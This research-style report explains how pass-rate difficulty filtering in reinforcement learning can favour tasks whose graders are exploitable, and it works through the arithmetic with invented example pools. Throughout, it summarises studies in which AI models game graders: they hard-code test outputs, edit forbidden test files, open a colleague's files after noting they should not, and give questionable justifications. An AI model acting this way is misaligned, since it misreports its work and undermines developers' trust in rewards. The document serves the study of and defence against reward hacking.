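# How Difficulty Filtering Can Keep Exploitable Tasks in Reinforcement Learning Data

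## How training tasks are graded, sampled and filtered

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make behaviour like that in high-scoring attempts more likely. AI developers have built large collections of tasks for this purpose, first in mathematics and coding and more recently in office work, but they seldom train on all of them. They commonly use difficulty filtering, which means measuring how often a model passes each task, discarding the tasks it always or never passes, and training on the rest. Developers take an occasional pass as a sign that a task is hard but possible, though whether that inference is safe depends on what counts as a pass.

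### One task, eight attempts

A task consists of a prompt, the setting the model works in, and a grader, which is the program or model that scores the result. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced one task through training. The task comes from SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 software tasks drawn from GitHub, and concerns pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data.

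The prompt is the text of an issue (a request filed with the project), and the model works in a copy of the pandas code from before the fix. The request is to deprecate passing raw JSON text to the function read_json. Users who do this should get a warning and should wrap the text in a StringIO object instead. The issue doesn't specify the wording of the warning. The model reads files, runs commands, edits the code and ends with a patch, which is a set of changes. The whole run from prompt to patch is one attempt, also called a rollout or sample in papers.

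The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed on the old code and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. For this task, one hidden test checks whether the warning matches the pandas developers' sentence word for word.

In the group of attempts that Zhang and colleagues show, all eight patches add the warning. Two reproduce the developers' sentence and earn 1. The other six earn 0, and four of those fail only that test. The pass rate, the share of attempts the grader accepts, is therefore 2 in 8, or 25%.

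A false negative is a correct solution that the grader rejects. The four patches with the wrong wording look like false negatives, since the prompt didn't specify the wording. A clearer case involves moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, removing a permission that does not exist raises an error in Amazon's service but not in moto. A hidden test requires both the right error and an exact message that the issue does not contain. The base model (before reinforcement learning) failed all eight attempts. After Zhang and colleagues added one sentence that gave the message, it passed seven.

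A false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. On another pandas task, a patch ignored the `into` argument, which the code had previously handled correctly. The patch still passed every original test because none of them covered that argument.

An exploit is a way to pass the grader without doing what the task asks, such as by hard-coding the value that passes a test. Some false positives are exploits, but many are ordinary mistakes, and the patch that ignored `into` may well be one of those mistakes.

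### From rewards to an update

To turn rewards into an update, many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its predecessor PPO relies on a separate estimate of how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one: the algorithm takes several attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage:

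advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the pandas group the mean is 0.25, so the two passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the six failing attempts are 0.25 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Some variants, including the one Zhang and colleagues used, skip the division, which doesn't change the signs. The algorithm then makes the text of attempts with positive advantages more probable and the text of the others less probable. In this group, the passing and failing attempts differ mainly in the wording of one sentence.

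If all eight attempts had passed instead, the mean would be 1, every difference would be zero, and the algorithm would not make any attempt more or less probable. The differences would also be zero if all eight failed. Researchers say that a group carries gradient if its rewards differ, where the gradient is the direction in which training moves the weights. A group with identical rewards takes as much compute to generate as any other, but its rewards don't move the weights. If attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, a group of eight carries gradient with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 and 15% at p = 0.02.

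The variance of the reward follows the same pattern. The average reward is p, so a pass is 1 − p above the average and a failure is p below it. Weighting the squared distances by how often each occurs gives p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a theory on this quantity in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They consider training with a penalty, of weight β, for moving away from the starting model, and argue that the distance between the starting model and the best reachable one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). This formula is a good approximation when β is large, but it is not a strict lower bound. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, it gives 0.125, while the paper's own exact expression gives a distance of 0.120. When β is small, the exact distance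 peaks at pass rates well below 50%, near p = 0.1 for β = 0.1, so the theory does not show that 50% is the ideal difficulty. It does support the claim about the two ends, because the distance is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 for any β.

### Why developers filter

One reason is the cost of compute. In a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of compute per task, while most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to buy. A task that yields only unanimous groups wastes compute that usually costs more than the task itself.

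Filtering can also determine whether a model improves during training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a decentralized training run, describes a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model on a public set of mathematics problems. Rewards barely rose on the full set, but rose markedly when the set contained only problems that the model had solved between one and four times in eight. This is weak evidence that filtering helped, because the two runs used different problems. *QUBRIC* (2026), which studies tasks with written scoring rubrics, reports that removing the filter lowered the score by 6.8 percentage points on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a separate benchmark for chat models. Changing the filter's exact limits had a considerably smaller effect than removing it.

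The other reason for filtering is to remove tasks that nobody could solve, perhaps because the prompt omits something essential or the tests reject every reasonable answer. Such a task has a pass rate of zero, but so does a sound task that is too hard for the model. *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on agents for data analysis, combines both reasons in one rule meant to exclude prompts that are "either saturated or unsolvable". A filter's upper limit only saves compute, but developers rely on its lower limit both to save compute and to check quality.

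### Before training or during it

A developer can filter tasks once, before training starts. A reference model, often the same model about to be trained, attempts every task several times, and the developer keeps the tasks whose measured pass rates fall between two limits. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) uses this method but reduces the number of attempts, since sampling can stop at the first success when the aim is only to establish that a pass rate is above zero. The measured pass rates go out of date as the model improves during training.

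The alternative is to filter inside the training loop. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced a version called dynamic sampling. The system draws more prompts than it needs, makes 16 attempts at each, drops every prompt on which all or none succeed, and continues until the batch is full. Adding this step, the last of several changes to GRPO, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 points.

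A month later, in April 2025, Bae and colleagues tried narrower limits on pass rates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks. Without a filter the average was 26.3. Dropping only the prompts with pass rates of 0 or 1 gave 27.3, and keeping only those between 0.3 and 0.7 gave 30.1. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, filtering during training reached 29.8, while filtering beforehand reached 28.4 at best. Dropping only the prompts that the model never passed lowered the average to 24.9. Those prompts carry no gradient, so removing them should do no harm, and the drop looks like noise. It is larger than the one-point gain from dropping both ends, so the smaller gaps may be noise too. All of the experiments were on mathematics.

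Filtering during training takes extra computation, because the system generates attempts and then discards them. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a task needs about ten attempts, on average, to produce at least one pass and one failure when the chance of passing is p = 0.1. The formula, 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1, gives three attempts at p = 0.5 and fifty at p = 0.02. The *DAPO* team argues that the extra sampling need not slow a run down, because the longest answers usually dominate generation time. In the team's own experiment, the filtered run reached the same performance sooner than the unfiltered one.

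A prompt filtered out at one step can return at a later one, when the model has changed. However, *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes prompts with a pass rate above 0.8. Many developers filter both before and during training. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe selecting problems before training the 106-billion-parameter model of the same name. During training, they repeatedly sorted the problems into easy, normal and hard pools and removed groups of attempts that all received the same score.

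### The limits in use

Published limits on pass rates vary widely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, gives 20–80% as the range that many models have used for filtering before training. *QUBRIC* uses 20–50%, and *VeriGraph* uses 10–80%, which means one to six passes in eight attempts. *Act Wisely* (2026), on models that work with images and tools, accepts any mixture of successes and failures in eight attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) applies the same rule to software issues with 3 to 12 attempts each, but uses it to choose examples for the model to imitate. The pandas task about the JSON warning also had two passes in eight attempts by the base model, a 25% pass rate that would get it through all of these filters.

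People who build and buy tasks commercially described a much lower floor. Barber and Denain surveyed 18 people at start-ups that make training environments, at newer AI laboratories and at the leading ones. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One described discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, but saw a use for some tasks at 0% because they can become learnable after some training. These figures are working habits, and the interviews provide no experimental comparison of different floors.

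At a pass rate of 2%, only about one in seven groups of eight attempts produces a gradient, so a floor that low saves little compute unless the groups are much larger. The floor makes more sense as a test of feasibility, and one founder gave that reason for it, because a task with a 0% pass rate may be impossible. The founder accepted one other proof of feasibility, a blind solve, in which a second person solves the task without help from the known solution. A task that has been solved this way can stay even if the model's pass rate is zero.

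A person solving a task in good faith is better proof that the task has a solution than a model passing it once in 64 attempts, which shows only that the grader accepted something. The pass rate p is the sum of the honest pass rate s, the share of attempts that are correct and accepted, and the false-pass rate g, the share that are incorrect but accepted. One success establishes that p is above zero, but the task is feasible only if s is above zero, and a filter uses only p. An exploit-only task has no solution as stated but can be passed with an exploit, so s is zero and p equals g.

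The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting a grader, as the most important quality of a task. One wanted a guarantee that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". A minimum pass rate does not guarantee this, because it relies on the assumption that a pass proves a task can be solved.

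## Why a task with no honest solution can be passed some of the time

Suppose a model passes a task in two of eight attempts. If both passing patches are correct, the honest pass rate s is 0.25 and the false-pass rate g is 0. If both hard-code the value that a test checks for, s is 0 and g is 0.25. With one of each, s and g are both 0.125. The pass rate p is 0.25 in all three cases, so a difficulty filter treats them alike.

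### Four kinds of task

The possible values of s and g depend on whether work that follows the prompt can pass the grader and whether work that doesn't follow it can pass too.

| | Grader accepts only correct work | Grader can be exploited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Solvable as stated** | p = s, anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the model's skill | p = s + g, a mixture of honest and false passes |
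| **Not solvable as stated** | p = 0 for every model | p = g, an exploit-only task |

When developers use a filter's lower limit to remove impossible tasks, it works for tasks in the bottom-left cell but fails for those in the bottom-right cell whenever the model finds the exploit often enough.

A sound task (top row) can also have s = 0 if it is too hard for the model. If its grader is exploitable, every pass is false, and the pass rate alone can't distinguish it from an exploit-only task. Training may later raise s on the hard task, but s will stay at 0 on the exploit-only task because it has no honest solution.

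### How a task becomes unsolvable as stated

Sometimes the tests contradict the prompt. *From Stories to Features* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models, includes an example built for an experiment. The model has to repair a function so that it returns the most frequent number in a list, or the smallest of the tied numbers if there is a tie. One test follows this rule, but another expects 8 for the list 3, 3, 8, 8, 1, where the rule gives 3. No function that follows the prompt can pass both tests.

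Conflicts like this also arise by accident. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) searched recent GitHub reports for phrases such as "wrong assertion" and confirmed 22 cases in which a project's tests conflicted with the intended behaviour. Because the search targeted complaints about tests, the number doesn't indicate how common such conflicts are.

Perhaps more often, the tests require something that the prompt never mentions, like the exact wording of the pandas warning. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) calls these tests overspecified and cites two audits by OpenAI of benchmarks made from GitHub issues. In SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. In the public part of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken, with overly strict tests among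 the main causes. The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark could be much lower. But developers who filter for difficulty are looking for tasks like these.

A task may also lack something that a solution needs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of that benchmark, looked for tests that read files that did not exist, as well as for contradictions and unstated requirements. It repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, but those 480 include solvable tasks whose tests were too weak.

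A task can also lack an honest solution because its time limit is too short. In another example from *From Stories to Features*, a function must add up 100,000 numbers in under 0.0001 seconds, which ordinary summation could not do on the machine used. But every non-empty list in the tests is a run of consecutive integers, so code tailored to such lists can pass. This small task is exploit-only, and its pass rate depends on how often the model notices the pattern and uses it.

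Finally, the reference answer may be wrong, or may be only one of several right answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) identified nine problems with such defects among 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. In some, a test case broke the problem's own rules. In others, the grader accepted only one of many valid outputs. Sometimes the accepted output followed a rule that a solver might guess, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. When the choice was arbitrary, passing was close to impossible without hard-coding the answers or changing the tests.

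### Lucky matches and deliberate gaming

The honest pass rate can stay above zero even when a task has an unstated requirement. The two pandas patches that passed did what the issue asked, so they count towards s, even though the model had no way to know that the wording mattered. A lucky match becomes less likely as the hidden detail becomes more arbitrary, until the task is unsolvable in practice.

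A model that games the same task would read the expected sentence in a test file and copy it, or alter the test. This earns the same reward as a lucky match, but training reinforces different text. A lucky match reinforces one particular warning, which is of little use outside pandas. Gaming also reinforces the steps of finding the test and working backwards from it, which could work on many other tasks.

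Some passes are hard to classify. One LiveCodeBench grader required a particular number of decimal places, which varied between tests for no stated reason. A coding agent calculated the right answers and then hard-coded the format required by each test. Gabor and colleagues did not count this as reward hacking, because the agent had solved the problem itself.

### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured false passes directly by building tasks with no honest solution. It took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces a single expected value, so a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected value, so the function must return both 4 and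 5 for the same input.

For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that the altered tests rejected both the project's real fix and an empty patch. They dropped alterations that accepted either one, which were 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. This left 349 tasks, each in both versions. The 103 LiveCodeBench problems did not get this check because they had no standard solutions.

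In the main experiments, Zhong and colleagues instructed the model to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. The model could still read and edit the test files, and it could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Because a solution that follows the specification must fail the altered test, the researchers counted every pass as a violation and called the share of tasks passed the cheating rate. In the notation above, this is g averaged over tasks.

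*ImpossibleBench* reports pass rates on the one-off SWE-bench tasks of 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. On the conflicting versions, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Rates were much lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

Some of these passes are not clearly dishonest. In one Django task, the code had to stop using two outdated option names to resolve the issue, but had to prefer one of them to pass the altered test. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Gabor and colleagues add that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even when the instructions forbid it.

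Biyani and Dvijotham altered 349 SWE-bench tasks in the same style. In 51 of them, the altered test checked behaviour that the issue didn't specify. For example, one issue was about stacking matrices, but the altered value belonged to a matrix multiplication. Code that passes such a test doesn't contradict the issue, even if it breaks something else.

#### Prompt wording

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, all of which forbade changing the tests. The loosest asked the model to implement the function and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with either of the two loosest prompts, but with the strictest one, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The prompt made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original problems,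 so a developer who measured only those scores would not have noticed the effect on cheating.

Wording mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting versions from 54% to 66%, and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting the models end the run by asking for human help had a larger effect, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. In training that rewards only passing the tests, a model that stops and reports a flaw gets the same reward as one that fails.

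#### Test access

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate fell almost to zero, but scores on the original tasks also dropped. Making the tests read-only blocked edits and preserved those scores. This helped most with models like Opus 4.1, since Claude models mainly cheated by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more methods, such as writing special cases for particular tests or changing how values are compared, which read-only access doesn't prevent.

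The result for hidden tests limits how far these rates apply to training data, because SWE-Gym's tests are hidden too. If one of those tests contradicts the issue, the model will usually fail every attempt, and the filter's lower limit will remove the task. According to Zhong and colleagues, most of the few passes that remained when tests were hidden seemed to come from solutions general enough to handle unexpected tests. For g to be substantial, the model generally has to see the tests, guess their contents, or change something the grader depends on.

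*EvilGenie* gives a small example. Gabor and colleagues hid some test cases from the agents, and on the nine defective problems, three agents produced nine exploits in total. Eight passed all the visible tests, so a grader that used only those tests would have accepted them. A grader that also used the hidden tests would have accepted only three.

### Why the false-pass rate often lies between 0 and 1

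For a deliberate exploit to add to g, the model must look for a way around the task, find one and decide to use it, and the grader must then accept the result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the ones before. Then

g = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22

and a group of eight independent attempts will contain both passes and failures about 86% of the time. For g to be exactly 0, at least one step must never happen, and for g to be 1, all of them must happen every time.

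The first three steps are easiest to see in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which includes tasks in ten areas, such as protein design, chess and software. In most of them, the prompt implies that the model should do its own work, while a planted clue leads to a shortcut. In one protein-design run, Claude Opus 5 found a log showing where a colleague had stored some designs. It searched for them only after it had produced its own designs and the checker had rejected seven. It then wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's files, and opened one in its next step. The model tried to cheat in only 25% of its protein-design runs, even though every run offered the same kind of shortcut.

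On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and acted on a smaller share of the clues they found. Models can also fail at the last step. In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sometimes hard-coded only a few of the expected outputs and still failed the visible tests.

Repeated failure seems to make a model more likely to look for an exploit. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across models on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. The harness, the program that gives a model its tools, also matters. When Phan and colleagues replaced each developer's own harness with a general-purpose one, the average cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, while that of GPT-6 Astra hardly changed. So g depends on the model,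 the prompt and the tools as well as the task.

The published rates are averages over many tasks, so they don't show how often a model passes any single task. GPT-5's 54% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks could mean that it passes each task about half the time. It could also mean that it always passes about half of the tasks and never passes the rest, in which case a filter that drops pass rates of 0 and 1 would remove them all. The truth is probably in between. The protein-design runs suggest intermediate rates on individual tasks, because they shared one environment and differed mainly in the target protein. But *CheatBench* counts attempts to cheat, including unsuccessful ones, so its 25% is not a pass rate. Settling the question would require many attempts at each impossible task and a separate pass rate for each.

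### Measurements on newer models

Biyani and Dvijotham report an 81% cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, close to GPT-5's 76% on the one-off tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. They don't describe the prompt or the test access, and a difference in either could easily explain the five-point gap. The 81% figure still suggests that newer models continue to cheat.

The results in *CheatBench* vary far more. Overall cheating rates run from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. In the software category, cheating means looking for an existing fix instead of writing one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did this on none of the tasks, Kimi K3 on 53% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 68%. Phan and colleagues avoided obviously impossible tasks because a model might reasonably treat such a task as broken and try to repair it. Their rates therefore measure how often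 models cheat when success seems possible, and aren't directly comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*.

Developers publish some figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Gabor and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which an automated classifier flagged 14% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and 1% by Sonnet 4.5 on a set of coding tasks prone to reward hacking. Anthropic has not released the tasks or shown how accurate the classifier is, so outsiders can't check whether the drop reflects better behaviour or exploits that the classifier missed. The card for Claude Opus 4.1 includes an evaluation on impossible tasks, but Zhong and colleagues note that Anthropic did not disclose how it built or scored them.

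### Exploitation and difficulty

A difficulty filter steers training towards tasks that a model often fails, so exploitable tasks would be a bigger problem if models exploited hard tasks more often than easy ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested this with 13 models on multi-step work such as cleaning data and analysing logs. All the tasks had honest solutions. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but offered the same opportunities for exploits as the standard versions.

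All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to be significant by itself. Thaman concludes that exploits become attractive when honest work gets long compared with the shortcut.

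Longer runs also give a model more chances to stumble on an exploit. An honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones, nearly twice as many. The rates for o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7, so the extra length alone could explain their increases. Length is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o, whose rate more than quadrupled, from 0.9% to 4.1%.

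Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Exploitation rose sharply at chains of five, and the fifth step was the first whose result the model couldn't check. That fits the idea that models take shortcuts when they are unsure of passing honestly, though each model attempted only five chains of each length. In both experiments, Thaman counted actions such as reading the grader's private files as exploits, whether or not the final answer was correct. The rates therefore measure how often models tried an exploit, and g could be lower.

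*EvilGenie* suggests that solvability has a larger influence than difficulty. On the 145 problems without defects, OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded test cases 0.7% of the time. Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so 2.1% of the time, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. On the nine defective problems, the three agents hard-coded test cases for four, three and two problems respectively (44%, 33% and 22%). Nine problems are too few to give precise rates, but difficulty is unlikely to explain such a wide gap because all the problems came from LiveCodeBench's hard category.

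These rates are also much higher than those in *ImpossibleBench*, where GPT-5 passed about 0% and Sonnet 4 about 5% of comparable impossible contest problems when they had a full set of tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code a valid alternative answer than a wrong one. If that is right, models would exploit the overly strict tests found in real datasets more often than artificial contradictions. But the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* may explain the difference just as well, since it greatly lowered GPT-5's rate in the comparison of prompts.

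Gabor and colleagues saw no clear trend in exploitation by model release date, although Anthropic's reasoning models exploited less as they became more capable. They warn that exploitation may not have declined overall even for those models, because better models can solve more of a fixed set of problems honestly but may still exploit harder problems outside the set.

Zhong and colleagues found that models passed the impossible version of a SWE-bench task more often when the original task was easier, which is the opposite of the relationship Thaman found. They suggest that on a difficult task, a model may need more time to understand the code even just to cheat.

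The two findings are compatible, because Thaman made the honest work harder but did not change the shortcuts. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* had no honest solution, and a more complicated codebase probably made the shortcuts harder. Exploit-only tasks may therefore have their highest pass rates when the surrounding work is simple. A developer who treats an intermediate pass rate as a sign of useful difficulty could have an easy task with one broken test.

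## How a pass-rate filter changes the mix of tasks

Filtering raises the share of exploit-only tasks in the data when it keeps a larger fraction of them than of the other tasks. If a filter discards half of the pool but keeps nearly all the exploit-only tasks, their share roughly doubles, although their number hasn't grown. If the filter also keeps nearly all the other tasks, the share hardly changes.

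### The chance of surviving

Take a simple rule: make n attempts at a task, and keep it if at least one passes and at least one fails. The task then survives exactly when its attempts form a group that carries gradient. If attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, that happens unless all n pass or all n fail, so the probability is

S(p) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this formula to argue that training is most efficient when about half of the attempts pass. With eight attempts, S is 66% at a pass rate of 0.125 and 90% at 0.25. The curve is symmetrical, so a task with a pass rate of 0.75 also survives 90% of the time. The filter therefore removes very few tasks with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75.

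Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish two kinds of wrong reference answer in mathematics problems. They call a wrong answer inactive if the model never produces it, so every attempt fails and the group of attempts provides no gradient. A wrong answer is active if the model sometimes produces it, and training then rewards it. A pass-rate filter removes every problem with an inactive wrong answer but keeps many with active ones. A wrong answer counts as active if the model has any chance of producing it, but if the model gives that answer once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight will contain both passes and failures only 0.8% of the time.

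### A worked example

The pool below is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of any real dataset. It has 1,000 tasks, and the reference model attempts each one eight times.

| Kind of task | Tasks before | Pass rate | Chance of survival | Expected survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, medium difficulty | 400 | 0.5 | 99.2% | 397 |
| Sound, too easy | 300 | 0.99 | 7.7% | 23 |
| Unsolvable, robust grader | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
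| Exploit-only | 100 | 0.3 | 94.2% | 94 |
| **All** | **1,000** | | | **514** |

Exploit-only tasks were 10% of the pool and are now 94 of 514, or about 18%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that works for any pool. If q is the exploit-only share before filtering and A is the average survival probability of all the other tasks, then

share after filtering = q × S(g) / [q × S(g) + (1 − q) × A]

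Here A is (397 + 23 + 0) / 900, or about 0.467, and the formula gives 0.0942 / (0.0942 + 0.420) ≈ 0.183.

The filter has removed all 200 unsolvable tasks with robust graders and 277 of the 300 easy tasks, which is much of what the developer wanted. The total number of unsolvable tasks has fallen from 300 to 94, but all 94 have exploitable graders.

Under GRPO, the groups that this filter discards wouldn't have changed the weights anyway, so exploit-only tasks would supply about 18% of the groups that carry gradient with or without the filter. The filter changes how many gradient-carrying groups the model trains on at each step. In an unfiltered batch with one group per task, 94 of the 1,000 groups would be exploit-only and carry gradient. Dynamic sampling refills the batch until it has 1,000 mixed groups, and about 183 of those would come from exploit-only tasks. This almost doubles both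 the useful training signal per step and the signal from exploits.

Mixed groups don't all contribute equally to the training signal. Zhu and colleagues count the pairs of one pass and one failure in a group, which is k(n − k) for k passes in n attempts. A group of eight has 16 such pairs if four attempts pass, but only 7 if one does. In their version of GRPO, the sum of the squared advantages is proportional to this number. Weighting the tasks in the example by pairs gives the exploit-only tasks 17% of the signal, so counting each task equally is a fair approximation here.

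### When the share rises and when it falls

Changing g and leaving the other 900 tasks alone gives these results:

| False-pass rate g | Chance of survival | Exploit-only share after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 7.4% |
| 0.10 | 57.0% | 11.9% |
| 0.30 | 94.2% | 18.3% |
| 0.50 | 99.2% | 19.1% |
| 0.90 | 57.0% | 11.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 1.8% |

The filter raises the share of exploit-only tasks only when g is between about 0.08 and 0.92. It lowers the share when g is 0.01, because the exploit is so rare that the task usually looks impossible, and when g is 0.99, because the exploit is so reliable that the task usually looks too easy.

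Filtering raises the share of exploit-only tasks whenever S(g) > A, meaning that these tasks survive more often than the other tasks do on average. Before filtering, the odds of picking an exploit-only task are 1 to 9. Filtering multiplies those odds by S(g)/A, which is about 2 at g = 0.3.

A real pool would contain exploits with many values of g. If g were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average survival probability would be (n − 1)/(n + 1). For eight attempts, that is 78%, and the exploit-only share would become 15.6%.

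The effect of filtering depends just as much on the rest of the pool. If all 900 other tasks had a pass rate of 0.5, A would be 99.2%, and with g = 0.3, filtering would lower the share of exploit-only tasks from 10% to 9.5%. A filter can raise the share of exploit-only tasks only if it has many other tasks to remove.

Real pools often contain many tasks that the filter would remove. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes screening software tasks with the model Qwen3.6-27B. The model never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%, which leaves 13.9% with mixed results. A developer can compare S(g) with this overall figure without knowing which tasks are exploitable, because S(g) is above the average for the other tasks exactly when it is above the average for the whole pool. With eight attempts per task, the filter would raise the share of exploit-only tasks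 for any g between about 0.02 and 0.98. At g = 0.3, it would multiply their share by almost 7, so if they made up 1% of the pool, they would make up nearly 7% of the training set.

A pool of mathematics problems that are mostly too easy can give a similar result. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes a pool of about 78,000 problems, of which the model always solved most, never solved 6.3%, and had mixed results on 12.2%. Keeping only the problems with mixed results could therefore multiply the share of exploit-only problems by up to about 8. In this kind of data, exploit-only problems would mostly be those with a wrong reference answer that the model sometimes gives. The figures for both pools show how strongly a filter could concentrate exploit-only tasks, but not how many each pool contains.

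#### Narrower limits and more attempts

Many filters are stricter than the rule above. *sGPO* (2026), a method that plans training from measured pass rates, drops tasks with pass rates above 0.75. It also sets aside tasks with no pass in eight attempts, but mixes a fraction of them back in during training. Without that mixing, these limits would raise the exploit-only share of the invented pool to 19.6%, mainly because they remove nearly all the remaining easy tasks.

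Pass-rate limits of 20–50%, which *QUBRIC* uses, would raise the share of exploitable tasks to 22%. Fewer tasks of both kinds would survive, but tasks with a pass rate of 0.3 would survive more often than those with a pass rate of 0.5. The result depends on how often the exploit works, and for one that works 70% of the time, the same limits would lower the share to about 7%. Shifting the limits towards harder tasks therefore removes more tasks with reliable exploits and favours those with less reliable ones.

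Making more attempts doesn't solve the problem. Under the original rule, the share in the worked example is still 18% with 16 attempts, the number *DAPO* uses. The range of g in which filtering raises the share widens to between about 0.04 and 0.96, because the extra attempts are more likely to include rare exploits and failures.

### A floor of one success

Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts as a sign that a task is feasible. An exploit-only task clears that floor with probability

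1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

An exploit that works 1% of the time has an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts, a 47% chance in 64 and a 72% chance in 128. The floor still removes every unsolvable task whose grader is robust, but it gets worse at removing exploit-only tasks as the number of attempts grows. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and describes large-scale sampling as a "probability amplifier" for answers that a smaller sample would have missed.

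Developers have good reason to make that many attempts, because a small sample also misses sound tasks. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied 1,023 mathematics problems with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. An earlier method had excluded 218 hard problems because each had no recorded reward in at least one of five training runs. In a later test with 128 attempts per problem, the model passed 116 of those 218 at least once. Some of the 116 are presumably sound problems worth retrying, but the passes don't show which ones.

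Requiring two successes instead of one filters out more exploitable tasks, but it also loses some of the hard tasks that the large sample was meant to find. In 64 attempts, an exploit that works 1% of the time has a 47% chance of producing at least one pass but only a 13% chance of producing at least two. For a sound task that the model solves 3% of the time, the chance of meeting the minimum falls from 86% to 58%.

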